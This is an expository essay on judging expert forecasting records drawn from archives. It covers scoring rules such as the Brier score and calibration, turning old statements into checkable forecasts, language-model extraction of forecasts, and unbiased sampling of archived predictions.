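# Judging expert forecasts from archives of past statements: sampling, quotation and the choice of comparison

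## What a forecasting record is, and why it is sought in archives

A forecasting record is a set of statements that a person or group made about the future, matched with what later happened. People use these records to decide how much to trust an economist on next year's growth, an engineer on when a new machine will arrive, or an intelligence analyst on the next war. Few experts keep a record of their own, so their forecasts usually have to be collected from archives, meaning any stored body of past statements, such as newspapers, books, journals, reports, transcripts and databases.

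Most people who use archives of past forecasts use them as a source of anecdotes. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) noticed that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. One that looks prescient is John Maynard Keynes's warning in 1919, after the Treaty of Versailles, that "great privation and great risks to society have become unavoidable", which Poast (2023) cites in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, includes a failed one, Herbert Simon's forecast in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. The site's only categories are falsified and open, so it leaves out forecasts that came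 true.

Neither list can show how often experts are right, because each leaves out the cases that would count against it. Suppose 1,024 commentators each toss a coin every December to forecast whether the stock market will rise or fall in the coming year. After ten years, one of them, on average, will have a perfect score by chance alone. Conversely, an excellent forecaster who is right nine times in ten will make fifty mistakes in 500 forecasts, enough to fill a long list of errors. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, makes the same point about Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous online for predicting the war between the United States and Iran. She writes that the call was real but lacked "a denominator". By her account, he has made hundreds of predictions, most of them wrong or still unresolved.

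### From a statement to a score

A forecast is a statement about the future that later facts can show to be right or wrong. For example, a 1980 forecast in Muehlhauser's essay predicted that the world's population would grow by 55 percent, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. Facts cannot refute "AI is a risk", which Mouynes calls a theme and gives as typical of the outlooks that banks and consultancies publish each December. The date matters as much as the event. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, states that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". It publishes forecasts for the coming twelve months, grades them a year later and marks down those that came true too late.

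Resolution means deciding whether a forecast came true once its target date has passed. The world had about 6.1 billion people in 2000, so the 1980 forecast was about 4 percent too high. A grader who tolerates an error of 5 percent would record a hit, while one who tolerates only 1 percent would record a miss.

The hit rate is the share of resolved forecasts that came true. The State of AI Report has published 78 forecasts since 2018 and graded 69 of them, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is therefore 48 percent, or 57 percent if each partial hit counts as half a hit. Whether 48 percent is good depends on how hard the forecasts were and how sure the forecasters felt, neither of which the hit rate measures. As Muehlhauser points out, someone who is right half the time should be judged differently if he claimed 90 percent confidence than if he claimed 50 percent.

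Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives 70 percent to each of twenty events and fourteen happen, she is perfectly calibrated on those twenty; if only ten happen, she was overconfident. Large groups can be well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but with a systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas.

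The Brier score rolls accuracy and confidence into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) calculate that a forecast of 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 percent always scores 0.25. Forecasters also get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, she expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q) and is lowest when p = q.

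A good Brier score and good calibration are different things, as Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, stress. Imagine a hundred days on thirty of which it rains, and three forecasters:

| Forecaster | What the forecaster states | What happens | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% every day | rain on 30 of 100 days | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% on 40 days, 10% on 60 days | rain on 24 of the 40, and on 6 of the 60 | 0.15 |
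| Carla | 100% on 30 days, 0% on 70 days | rain on 25 of the 30, and on 5 of the 70 | 0.10 |

Anna's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Ben's are just as well calibrated and also distinguish wet days from dry ones. Carla has the best score, but when she says rain is certain, it fails to fall one time in six, so a farmer who relied on her certainty could lose a harvest.

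To separate these qualities, Tetlock and colleagues split the score into calibration error, plus a term for the uncertainty of the events themselves (here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), minus a term for the forecaster's skill at doing better than the overall frequency. Ben's three terms are 0, 0.21 and 0.06. Statisticians call the third term "resolution", a word also used, in an unrelated sense, for a grader's decision that a forecast came true.

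### Asking in advance and looking back

These calculations need a set of forecasts, and how the set came to exist matters a good deal. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes three origins. Experimenters may ask for forecasts to test the forecasters. A market may produce them as a by-product, since a price implies an expectation. Or people may make forecasts because somebody wants to use them, with evaluation as an afterthought.

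A designed study belongs to the first group. The researcher writes the questions, chooses who will answer them, asks for probabilities and decides in advance how to judge the outcomes. Philip Tetlock's study of political experts is the best-known example. In one part of it, forecasters judged how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare that it had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if it was backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. The forecasters' scores can be compared because they all answered the same questions, and the full set of forecasts to be scored was fixed before anyone knew the outcomes.

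In an archive study, a researcher collects what people wrote or said for other purposes, decides which statements amount to forecasts, and then grades them. Mouynes took 135 year-ahead outlooks that fifteen institutions, among them Goldman Sachs, Citi and the IMF, had published over a decade, and scored them against a public rubric. A second researcher scored all of them independently. Only 16 percent named the event that later moved markets. This is a harsher test than a hit rate, because an outlook can contain ten true forecasts and still omit that event. In a 2012 report, the Tauri Group assessed 2,092 old technology forecasts that were specific and complete enough to check.

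A researcher who takes forecasts from archives gives up control over who made them, what subjects they covered and whether they included probabilities. An expert who expected nothing unusual probably published nothing, so the archive is short of the dull forecasts that tend to come true.

Researchers use archives first of all because a well-run experiment on forecasts ten years ahead takes at least ten years. Tetlock asked his long-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year answers came due in 2022. One question from 1997, on the use of nuclear weapons in combat within a century, stays open until 2097. Even after the wait, the data may be poor. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and thirty-four in 1997, working fast, on a scale with no step between zero and 10 percent. That was far too coarse for rare events, and 65 percent of all the judgements were zeros. Tetlock and colleagues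 list these faults themselves, but by the time they could score the answers, it was decades too late to fix the questions.

The other reason for using archives is that nobody can go back and question the experts of 1965. Many are dead, and those still alive know how things turned out, so the only evidence of what past generations forecast is what they left on paper and tape. AI models can be tested as if the date were earlier, up to a point. Wang and colleagues posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 to models whose initial training had ended before that date, let them search only material published earlier, and scored the answers at once.

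Archives also have one advantage over designed studies, because they record what experts chose to tell the public. Tetlock's forecasters gave quick answers under a promise of anonymity, whereas experts put their names to published reports, and readers may have acted on them. A sample of published statements is therefore better evidence of how far to trust experts' public statements.

### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

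Muehlhauser asked the narrower question of how accurate forecasts are when they are made at least ten years ahead. He searched for systematic evaluations of old forecasts of this kind. He also considered grading some himself, but decided the result would not be worth the effort. He then commissioned a follow-up study from researchers who had already done a large evaluation. He still thought he had learned little of value, and he gave seven reasons why.

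Vagueness is first on his list. One forecast in a set from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The dates are clear, but no one wrote down how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Another forecast from the same year was for "wide access" to a central data store. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

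Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and older at about 232 million in 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the true figure, but these disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

Past forecasters seldom put their confidence into numbers. They wrote "possibly" or "likely", if anything, and readers interpret such words very differently. The notes that Open Philanthropy published with the essay quote an example from a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned Bay of Pigs landing a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against. President Kennedy, who never heard the odds, thought it meant the chances were much better.

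A fourth difficulty is the lack of a baseline, a simple forecast that an expert ought to beat. Without one, a person can build an excellent record from easy predictions, such as Muehlhauser's example that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. For the same reason, it is unfair to rank a weather forecaster against someone who forecasts rare disasters. A poll of educated laypeople at the time would have served as a baseline, but hardly anyone took one.

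Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try to be accurate. Even for the most prominent long-range studies he knew, he found no sign that the original team or its funders ever went back to check the forecasts. A poor record may therefore reflect a lack of effort as much as a limited ability to predict.

His sixth obstacle is the difficulty of identifying causes. The Tauri Group found that forecasts from numerical trends came true more often than forecasts from opinion. Extrapolation may be the better method, but people use it where they have a long series of data, and those subjects may be easier to forecast. Because the methods weren't assigned at random, we can't separate the two explanations.

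The last issue is relevance. Tetlock's questions were careful and closed, such as whether a party would keep its majority two elections later. The forecasts that Muehlhauser's colleagues attach to their grants are hasty and often vague, and many concern things with no precedent. Success or failure at one kind of forecast may reveal little about how someone would do at the other.

Some of these obstacles are easier to overcome than others. A researcher can set aside vague and uncheckable statements, though the remaining ones may not be typical. She can sometimes build a baseline afterwards by extending a data series that was available at the time. But she cannot recover missing probabilities, which only the forecaster knew, or supply an incentive that was absent in 1964. These problems are smaller over short horizons. A bank's year-end target for the S&P 500 share index has a number and a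 date, so Mouynes could easily check that banks expected gains in 2022, when the index fell 19 percent, and set their targets too low in 2023, when it rose 24 percent.

Whatever the horizon, the verdict on a forecasting record depends on four choices: which statements to include, how to read them, who grades them, and what to compare them with. The choice of statements alone can reverse the verdict. The forecasts that The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions preserves from the 1950s and 1960s expected too much too soon, whereas *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against the latest eighteen months and found that nearly everyone had expected progress to be too slow. Reading matters too. Poast recalls that John Mearsheimer's 1990 forecast of a return to large-scale war in Europe looks like a plain miss until one reads the first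 footnote, which makes it conditional on the end of NATO. Poast calls the forecast accurate, which is generous, since NATO survived and the forecast was never tested. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, while Mouynes brought in a second grader. The comparison matters because a fund can make money year after year and still trail the market. Mouynes gives the example that nine in ten active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 over the fifteen years to 2025.

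## Turning old statements into forecasts that can be scored

A researcher has to separate the forecasts in an old report from its explanations, warnings and plans before scoring them. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 3,881 judgements from six years of Canadian intelligence reports. About a quarter explained past or current events, and 15 percent were conditional, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". The remaining 2,315 were plain forecasts, of which Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514, or 39 percent of all the judgements collected. The analysts who wrote the reports had sorted the judgements themselves, help that archive researchers rarely get.

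### Warnings, scenarios, hopes and goals

One way to tell a forecast from similar statements is to ask what the author would have to concede if the event did not happen. A forecaster would have to concede an error, but someone who gave a warning may have nothing to concede, since she said only that a danger existed and often hoped to prevent it. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) imagine a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash fatally in the East China Sea by a certain date. If no clash occurs by then, an expert who warned of one can reply that it almost happened, and she may be right. A grader should count her warning as a forecast only if she said that the clash would happen or gave a probability for it.

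Scenarios are harder to score because they use the same confident tone as forecasts. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an imagined history of each year from 2022 to 2026. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, turned the first three years into separate forecasts and judged more than half of them completely right. For instance, Spicer treated the remark "The hype is building" as a forecast about 2022. Kokotajlo had offered the story as one way things might go but had tried to make it as realistic as he could, so it is reasonable to score the details but not to treat the whole story as something he expected.

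The same difficulty affects *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study that Muehlhauser commissioned. Muehlhauser chose documents that tried to say which events were likely, and wanted to avoid those that only described possible futures. Even so, 133 of the 435 forecasts that Mullins could check came from documents that used games and scenarios. Their hit rate was 30 percent, compared with 48 percent for forecasts from numerical trends. Some of that gap may exist because the scenario writers never expected every detail to come true.

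A grader who turns a hope into a forecast can easily score a prediction that the author never made. The magazine *MIT Technology Review* publishes lists of "breakthrough" technologies. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* is an attempt to score 40 of these picks by their sales, and only four had passed $10 billion. The editors had expressed enthusiasm, but the sales threshold was the grader's own reading of "breakthrough". A lower threshold would have given a higher hit rate, and the lists give no basis for choosing one.

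Goals raise a different problem, because the forecaster may be able to make them come true. One 1975 forecast in Muehlhauser's essay predicted that NASA's tracking and data relay satellites would send data at gigabit rates by 2000. It has a date and a number, so anyone can check it. But NASA was planning those satellites itself, so success would show that the agency could carry out a plan rather than foresee events beyond its control. A researcher can keep such statements in the sample if she labels them and reports their hit rate separately.

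Even careful rules can let conditional forecasts through. One example in Mullins's rulebook is a statement that rapid growth would follow if large companies entered a field or a very successful nanotechnology company emerged. Under the rulebook, the researcher splits this into two forecasts, but both are still conditional. If neither condition is met, neither forecast can be right or wrong.

### One sentence, several forecasts

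Splitting also changes the hit rate. One sentence in Kokotajlo's essay makes at least five claims about the largest AI models of 2023: they are bigger than before, they have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, training takes a year, and it uses up much of the chip maker Nvidia's output. Suppose an author writes nine simple forecasts, three of which come true, and one sentence like this, with four of its five parts coming true. A grader who treats the long sentence as a single forecast records a miss, and the hit rate is 3 out of 10, or 30 percent. A grader who splits it gets 7 out of 14, or 50 percent.

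Counting a five-part sentence as one forecast or as five is valid either way, but the two counts measure different things. The whole sentence is a much bolder forecast than any one of its parts. If each part has an 80 percent chance of coming true and the parts are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Splitting the sentence hides that boldness. It also makes the sample look larger than it is, because the parts usually come true or fail together. For example, a larger model will normally cost more to train.

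The wording can change in the process too. One forecast in Mullins's rulebook is that there will be more error messages in future and that they will be more helpful. The first half becomes "there will be error messages", which is far easier to get right than the original.

Long documents cause a similar problem, because a wordy author contributes more forecasts. Mullins checked 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35 percent) succeeded. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Facing the Future* supplied 76 of the 435, with a hit rate of 25 percent. If each of the sixteen documents counts equally, the average hit rate is 39 percent. Mandel and Barnes counted a judgement only once if it appeared in both a report's summary and its main text. Researchers should choose their counting rules before they know the outcomes, since it is easy to find reasons for splitting the sentences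 that turned out well into several forecasts.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Climate models are a good example of how to score a conditional forecast. A model published in 1975 projects how much the planet will warm if greenhouse gases follow a certain path, but that path depends on economic growth, technology and politics. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) therefore scored old models twice, once on warming over time and once on warming relative to the change in radiative forcing, the heating effect of greenhouse gases and other influences. They looked for publications that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels assumed in projecting them, so that the condition was on record before the outcome. Their main analysis compared 17 projections with observed temperatures up to 2017 at the latest.

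First they compared the projected rate of warming with the observed rate. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

Then they corrected for what they call forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, in watts per square metre. They divided each model's warming (ΔT) by its forcing (ΔF), and multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing that a doubling of carbon dioxide produces:

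implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" compares how much warming the models and the real world each imply for a doubling of carbon dioxide. If a model projected 1 degree of warming from 2 watts per square metre of extra forcing, and the world warmed by half a degree from 1 watt, both imply 1.85 degrees per doubling. The model projected twice the warming that occurred, but it correctly estimated how much the climate warms for a given forcing. Of the 17 projections, 14 passed this test.

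The correction moved five projections from failing to passing, and one, which Mitchell published in 1970, from passing to failing. Like several models of its time, Mitchell's ignored the slow uptake of heat by the oceans, which made it warm too readily, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. These errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures came out right.

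The best-known case is the model that James Hansen's team published in 1988, with three scenarios. Scenario B, which the team thought perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54 percent. Its forcing grew 27 percent faster than the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model warmed about 21 percent too much for a given forcing, which is within the uncertainty.

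The rise from ten to fourteen passing projections still makes the models look somewhat too good. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than a forecast of no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Scores rose for all five projections that went from failing to passing, but fell for some others. Manabe's 1970 projection dropped from 0.84 to 0.51 and still passed, because scientists know past forcing only roughly, which widens the interval and makes it more likely to include zero.

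The number of projections to count is also debatable. Hansen's team presented Scenarios A and C as extremes on either side of B, so at most one of the three could match actual emissions. Without the two extremes, the tally is 10 out of 15 before the correction and 13 out of 15 after it.

McKitrick (2020), a critic of the study, separates the climate's response from the emissions forecast in the same way, and notes that the emissions forecasts come from outside the climate model. Whether to correct the score for errors in those forecasts depends on its purpose. A score meant to judge a climate scientist's understanding should be corrected, but a city planning its sea defences in 1988 needed to know the actual temperature, so the uncorrected score is the relevant one for that use.

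Few subjects allow this correction. It works for climate forecasts because warming is roughly proportional to forcing, and it becomes unreliable when a scenario departs far from reality, as Scenario C did by holding forcing almost constant after 2000. Nobody has a formula for how much war Europe would have seen without NATO, so no grader can correct Mearsheimer's 1990 forecast this way.

### Words for probability

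The Canadian reports are unusual because their analysts' numerical probabilities were preserved. Barnes had run the division that wrote them, a group of fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. Mandel explains in the magazine Policy Options that Barnes gave the analysts a fixed vocabulary in which each phrase stood for a number, so "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. The analysts recorded the numbers in internal drafts, but their readers in government saw only the words.

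Mandel and Barnes took the forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011. About 16 percent of the 2,315 forecasts had no numerical probability because the analysts had written "could" or "might". Two experts from outside the division determined the outcomes of the other 1,943, of which 1,562 were clear. Dropping forecasts by teams and those with missing data left 1,514.

The analysts did very well, with 94 percent of their forecasts on the right side of 50 percent. Their Brier score was 0.074, while forecasting the overall frequency for every event would have scored 0.240. Their main fault was underconfidence. The adjustment that best fitted the results raised 75 percent forecasts to 90 percent and 90 percent forecasts to 100 percent. Mandel and Barnes also checked whether the exclusions had improved the analysts' score. Counting every "could" and "might" as 50 percent worsened it only to 0.097,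 and a similar test with the unclear outcomes gave 0.090.

We can learn little from these results about forecasts a decade ahead. Tetlock and Mellers point out that 96 percent of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead, and that the analysts were almost perfectly right on more than half of them. But the coding method works for any archive whose authors agreed in advance on what their words meant. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study, Mandel and Barnes (2017) started with 3,622 forecasts and could turn the words into numbers for 2,013 of them. Again, the analysts were very well calibrated but underconfident.

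Most archives have no such agreement, and a researcher who wants probabilities has to guess them. Researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, developed a method for doing this and tried it on ten intelligence products. Events happened more often where the writers had used stronger language, which suggests that the wording is informative. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) used the approach to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market, in which analysts traded on the outcomes. Five other analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's forecasts were more accurate than these estimates.

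Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the reports' accuracy scores partly reflected the five readers' own forecasts. Each reader had given a personal forecast on a question just before reading the report, and these forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities the readers then attributed to the reports. Readers who were better forecasters also made the reports look more accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five.

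Neither figure is conclusive. Well-informed people tend to agree, so some correlation would appear even if the readers had put their own views aside. The 0.98 is based on only five people, who answered different sets of questions, and a reader with easy questions would do well on both measures. The readers' own forecasts had a better Brier score (0.194) than their estimates of what the reports implied (0.252), which is evidence against the method. But we can't tell from the data whether the reports were less accurate than the readers or the readers misjudged what the reports meant.

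There is good reason to suspect that readers misjudge the probability a forecaster's words were meant to convey. *Quantifying the qualities of language* reports that the CIA once tested how pilots understood words for probability and found wide disagreement, even in that small and uniform group. Muehlhauser wanted more validation of the method of guessing these probabilities before relying on it.

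Mullins avoided guessing by ignoring degrees of confidence. Her rulebook treats "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" alike, as forecasts that the event will happen, and excludes "may", "could" and "perhaps". This is simple to apply, but it penalizes forecasters for honestly expressing doubt. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who uses "likely" for events with a 60 percent chance is marked wrong four times in ten.

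### States that graders mistook for events

Even a forecast with a clear date and no ambiguous words can be misread. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the target date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would therefore succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Muehlhauser noticed when he received the results that this method treats every forecast as "X will first happen in about year Y".

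A 1975 forecast described the antennas that NASA's deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would have in 1985. The graders recorded a miss of 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. But the forecast was about 1985, so the natural check is whether the stations had those antennas that year.

Another forecast, from 1978, was that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, so the forecast was 3.3 percentage points too low. The graders recorded a failure because the rate had reached 55 percent in 1985, five years early, and the rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years on a twelve-year forecast.

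Forecasts of things that change slowly fare worst under this method, because an error in years is roughly the error in the quantity divided by its yearly change. Canadian women's employment rose by about 0.7 points a year in the late 1980s, so an error of 3.3 points becomes an error of nearly five years. If a quantity doubles every year, a forecast of half its true value is only one year out. For something that doesn't change at all, like the antennas, the supposed error is how long it has already been that way.

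Mullins's data contain a sign of the problem. Before running her statistical tests, she set aside twelve forecasts with extreme errors, all recorded as failures. In five of these, the event is dated earlier than the forecast. One of the five, from 1964, predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Her team suspected they had misread the forecast but still recorded it as a failure.

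The rule also made some forecasts look better than they were. Muehlhauser found forecasts that did not predict an event that could be dated, for example that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Many of these received a timing error of zero, as if the forecaster had named the exact year. Because the mistakes run in both directions, nobody can tell whether the overall hit rate of 35 percent is too high or too low. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thought that others might grade its forecasts again. Anyone who regrades them should first note whether each forecast concerns a first occurrence, a state on a given date, a quantity or an absence, since each needs a different check.

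### Extraction by language models

Collecting and reading old forecasts by hand is slow. The research group Arb spent about eight person-weeks on the forecasts of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether language models could do part of that work on a newspaper article by Asimov, in which Arb's coders had found 14 forecasts. In a typical run the model listed 15, which matched 10 of Arb's, and it gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had. Spicer suspected that, of the four it missed, the model had dismissed two about fertility as unrelated to technology and merged two about space with others on its list.

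OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 forecasts in the same article on different runs, even on settings meant to make its answers repeatable. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, varied less, finding 12 to 17. A hit rate from a single run therefore depends partly on how the model happened to divide the text.

Spicer had found 33 forecasts by hand in Kokotajlo's essay. When he tested o3-mini on it, the model extracted 29, of which he accepted 23, including two he had missed. One of those two was in a sentence that contained the word "predict". The model also merged separate claims into one and overlooked some forecasts, including one that AIs would not yet deceive people in clever ways.

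The model also invented dates. In the part of the essay about 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that China's leaders would privately bring forward their timetable for annexing Taiwan. The model turned this into a forecast about what the Chinese government would do by 2030, a year that does not appear in the passage. When asked in early 2025 to grade the forecast, it gave a grade without flagging that 2030 was still years away. Researchers can easily catch such mistakes by storing the original sentence beside each extracted forecast and rejecting any date that is missing from the source.

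People make mistakes too: Spicer added two columns of his table wrongly, so the yearly figures come to 35 forecasts although he gives the total as 33 elsewhere. The models he tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But even a better model cannot decide whether a sentence with five claims is one forecast or five. The researcher has to decide that and put it in the instructions, for human coders as much as for models.

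## Drawing a fair sample from an archive

After deciding what counts as one forecast, a researcher has to choose which forecasts to collect. Most archives hold far more than she can read, and starting with the forecasts she already knows would only produce another list of anecdotes. Pollsters solve a similar problem by choosing names at random from a list of voters. A researcher can sample old forecasts the same way, but she usually knows how things turned out before she starts choosing.

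### Whose forecasts, and from what list

A researcher first defines the population, the full set of forecasts she wants to draw conclusions about. She states whose forecasts they are, on what subject and from which years. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), for example, covers predictions that Americans made in those years about new technology and its effects. Without such a definition, she could easily change which forecasts count afterwards, for instance by deciding that someone whose forecasts failed was never really an expert.

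Wise found that fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise helped at most a little, and expertise in the particular subject did not help.

He also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. This is surprising, since most things stay the same from one year to the next. Perhaps dull forecasts were rarely printed, so the predictions of no change in the archives concerned cases in real doubt.

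The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool limited his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone* to a single invention. According to ibiblio, an online library, he examined what experts and others had said the telephone would do to people's lives, to learn who had foreseen its social effects and by what methods. With a subject this narrow, a researcher can look for every surviving prediction.

Pool chose the telephone knowing that it had succeeded. Selecting on the outcome in this way favours enthusiasts. Someone who forecast a great future for every new device would have been right about the telephone but wrong about the passenger airship. A researcher who wants to compare forecasting methods should therefore include inventions that failed. She can pick inventions from a list drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed, such as a catalogue of exhibits at a world's fair.

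The sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws the sample. It rarely matches the population, and forecasts missing from it cannot enter the sample. Old lists are the safest frames. A library's register of the books it bought in 1970 includes them regardless of how their forecasts turned out, while a list compiled today favours books that people still remember.

Choosing forecasters by their fame biases a sample less if they became famous before the outcomes were known. Herman Kahn wrote *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967, and a biographer of Kahn quoted by Open Philanthropy called it "the fundamental text" of futurology. The book established Kahn as the leader of the field long before 2000, so its reputation can't have depended on how its forecasts for that year turned out. It also helps to sample from a list that someone else made. The blogger Dan Luu, for example,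 took the futurists he graded from a list on Wikipedia.

A sampling frame with few sources is risky even if nobody chose them unfairly. In the 2018 study by Mullins, a NASA report had a hit rate of 68 percent and a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had one of 16 percent. A researcher who happened to use only one of them would have reached a very different verdict on long-range forecasting.

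### Fixing the rules before looking at outcomes

The researcher should next write down which statements from the frame will count. She should do this, and choose her counting rules, before she looks at the outcomes. Otherwise she will judge a vague forecast clear enough to include when it seems to have come true, or too vague when it seems to have failed.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) used fairly strict rules to choose forecasts. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that forecast military technology for 2020, and excluded those with too little technical detail or with a different or vague target date. They excluded Andrew Krepinevich's 1992 study of changes in warfare because it gave no date for its predictions. Including it because they thought those predictions prescient would have raised the hit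 rate.

Kott and Perconti were less strict with the five works they kept. One of them, the findings of a US Army project, includes forecasts for 2025. Another is a 1991 adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer, whose accuracy they call "uncanny". It contributed 12 of the 81 forecasts on their final list. They published their study in 2018, when most of the outcomes were already visible, and a novel with poor predictions might not have seemed as relevant to them. They rated the forecasts as quite accurate overall, which may be partly due to their choice of works.

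To help keep known outcomes from influencing which forecasts she selects, a researcher can put a dated copy of her selection rules in a public registry before she starts, as Mullins did for a 2018 study. Mullins later had to replace one of the planned documents, and readers could see the change because she had registered the plan. It also helps if one person extracts the forecasts and another looks up the outcomes. The person extracting them will still know some outcomes, since anyone who reads a 1985 forecast about the Soviet Union now knows that the country no longer exists. Simple rules, such as including every sentence that gives a future date, leave less room for that knowledge to affect the selection.

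### Taking everything or drawing at random

If the frame is small, the researcher can take everything in it. *The Year 2000* contains a list of 100 technology forecasts, and Richard Albright graded all of them in 2002, so he could not have skewed the result by picking the foolish or the brilliant ones. Kott and Perconti report that he judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, and fewer than about half in every other field.

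When there is too much to grade, she can number the items and let a computer choose. If she publishes the program and its starting number, anyone can repeat the draw. For a random sample of n forecasts with hit rate h, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about

1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

A simple random sample of 400 forecasts with a hit rate of 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 5 percentage points, whether the archive holds 10,000 forecasts or a million.

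A larger sample doesn't make up for biased selection. Suppose half of all the forecasts in an archive came true, but a reader is twice as likely to notice a failure as a success. For every 100 successes she collects, she will collect about 200 failures, so her hit rate will be about 33 percent. If she collects ten times as many forecasts, her margin of error will shrink, but her hit rate will still be about 33 percent instead of the true 50 percent.

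Newspapers don't come with numbered lists of forecasts, so a researcher draws issues at random and reads each one from beginning to end. A weekly magazine that ran for fifty years published about 2,600 issues. If she draws 130 of them, every forecast in the magazine has a 1 in 20 chance of entering the sample. Forecasts in the same issue may succeed or fail together, so the margin of error will be somewhat wider than the formula for a simple random sample gives.

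Taking only one forecast from each issue gives forecasts unequal chances of entering the sample, though it saves time. If a researcher draws an issue with only one forecast, that forecast is certain to be included, while each forecast in a New Year issue with ten has only a one in ten chance. New Year forecasts will therefore be underrepresented, and they may well differ from the rest, since editors ask for them and writers have to produce something.

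### When one expert made half the forecasts

A prolific expert skews the hit rate just as a long document does, even if the researcher collects everything. Imagine an archive with 200 forecasts by ten experts:

| Expert | Forecasts | Came true | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prolific columnist | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| One professor | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Eight others, each | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| **All ten together** | **200** | **90** | **45%** |

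The hit rate per forecast is 90 out of 200, or 45 percent. The hit rate per expert is the average of the ten experts' individual rates, (30 + 9 × 60)/10 = 57 percent. So a critic can truthfully write that most of the experts' forecasts failed, and a defender can truthfully write that nine out of ten experts were right more often than not.

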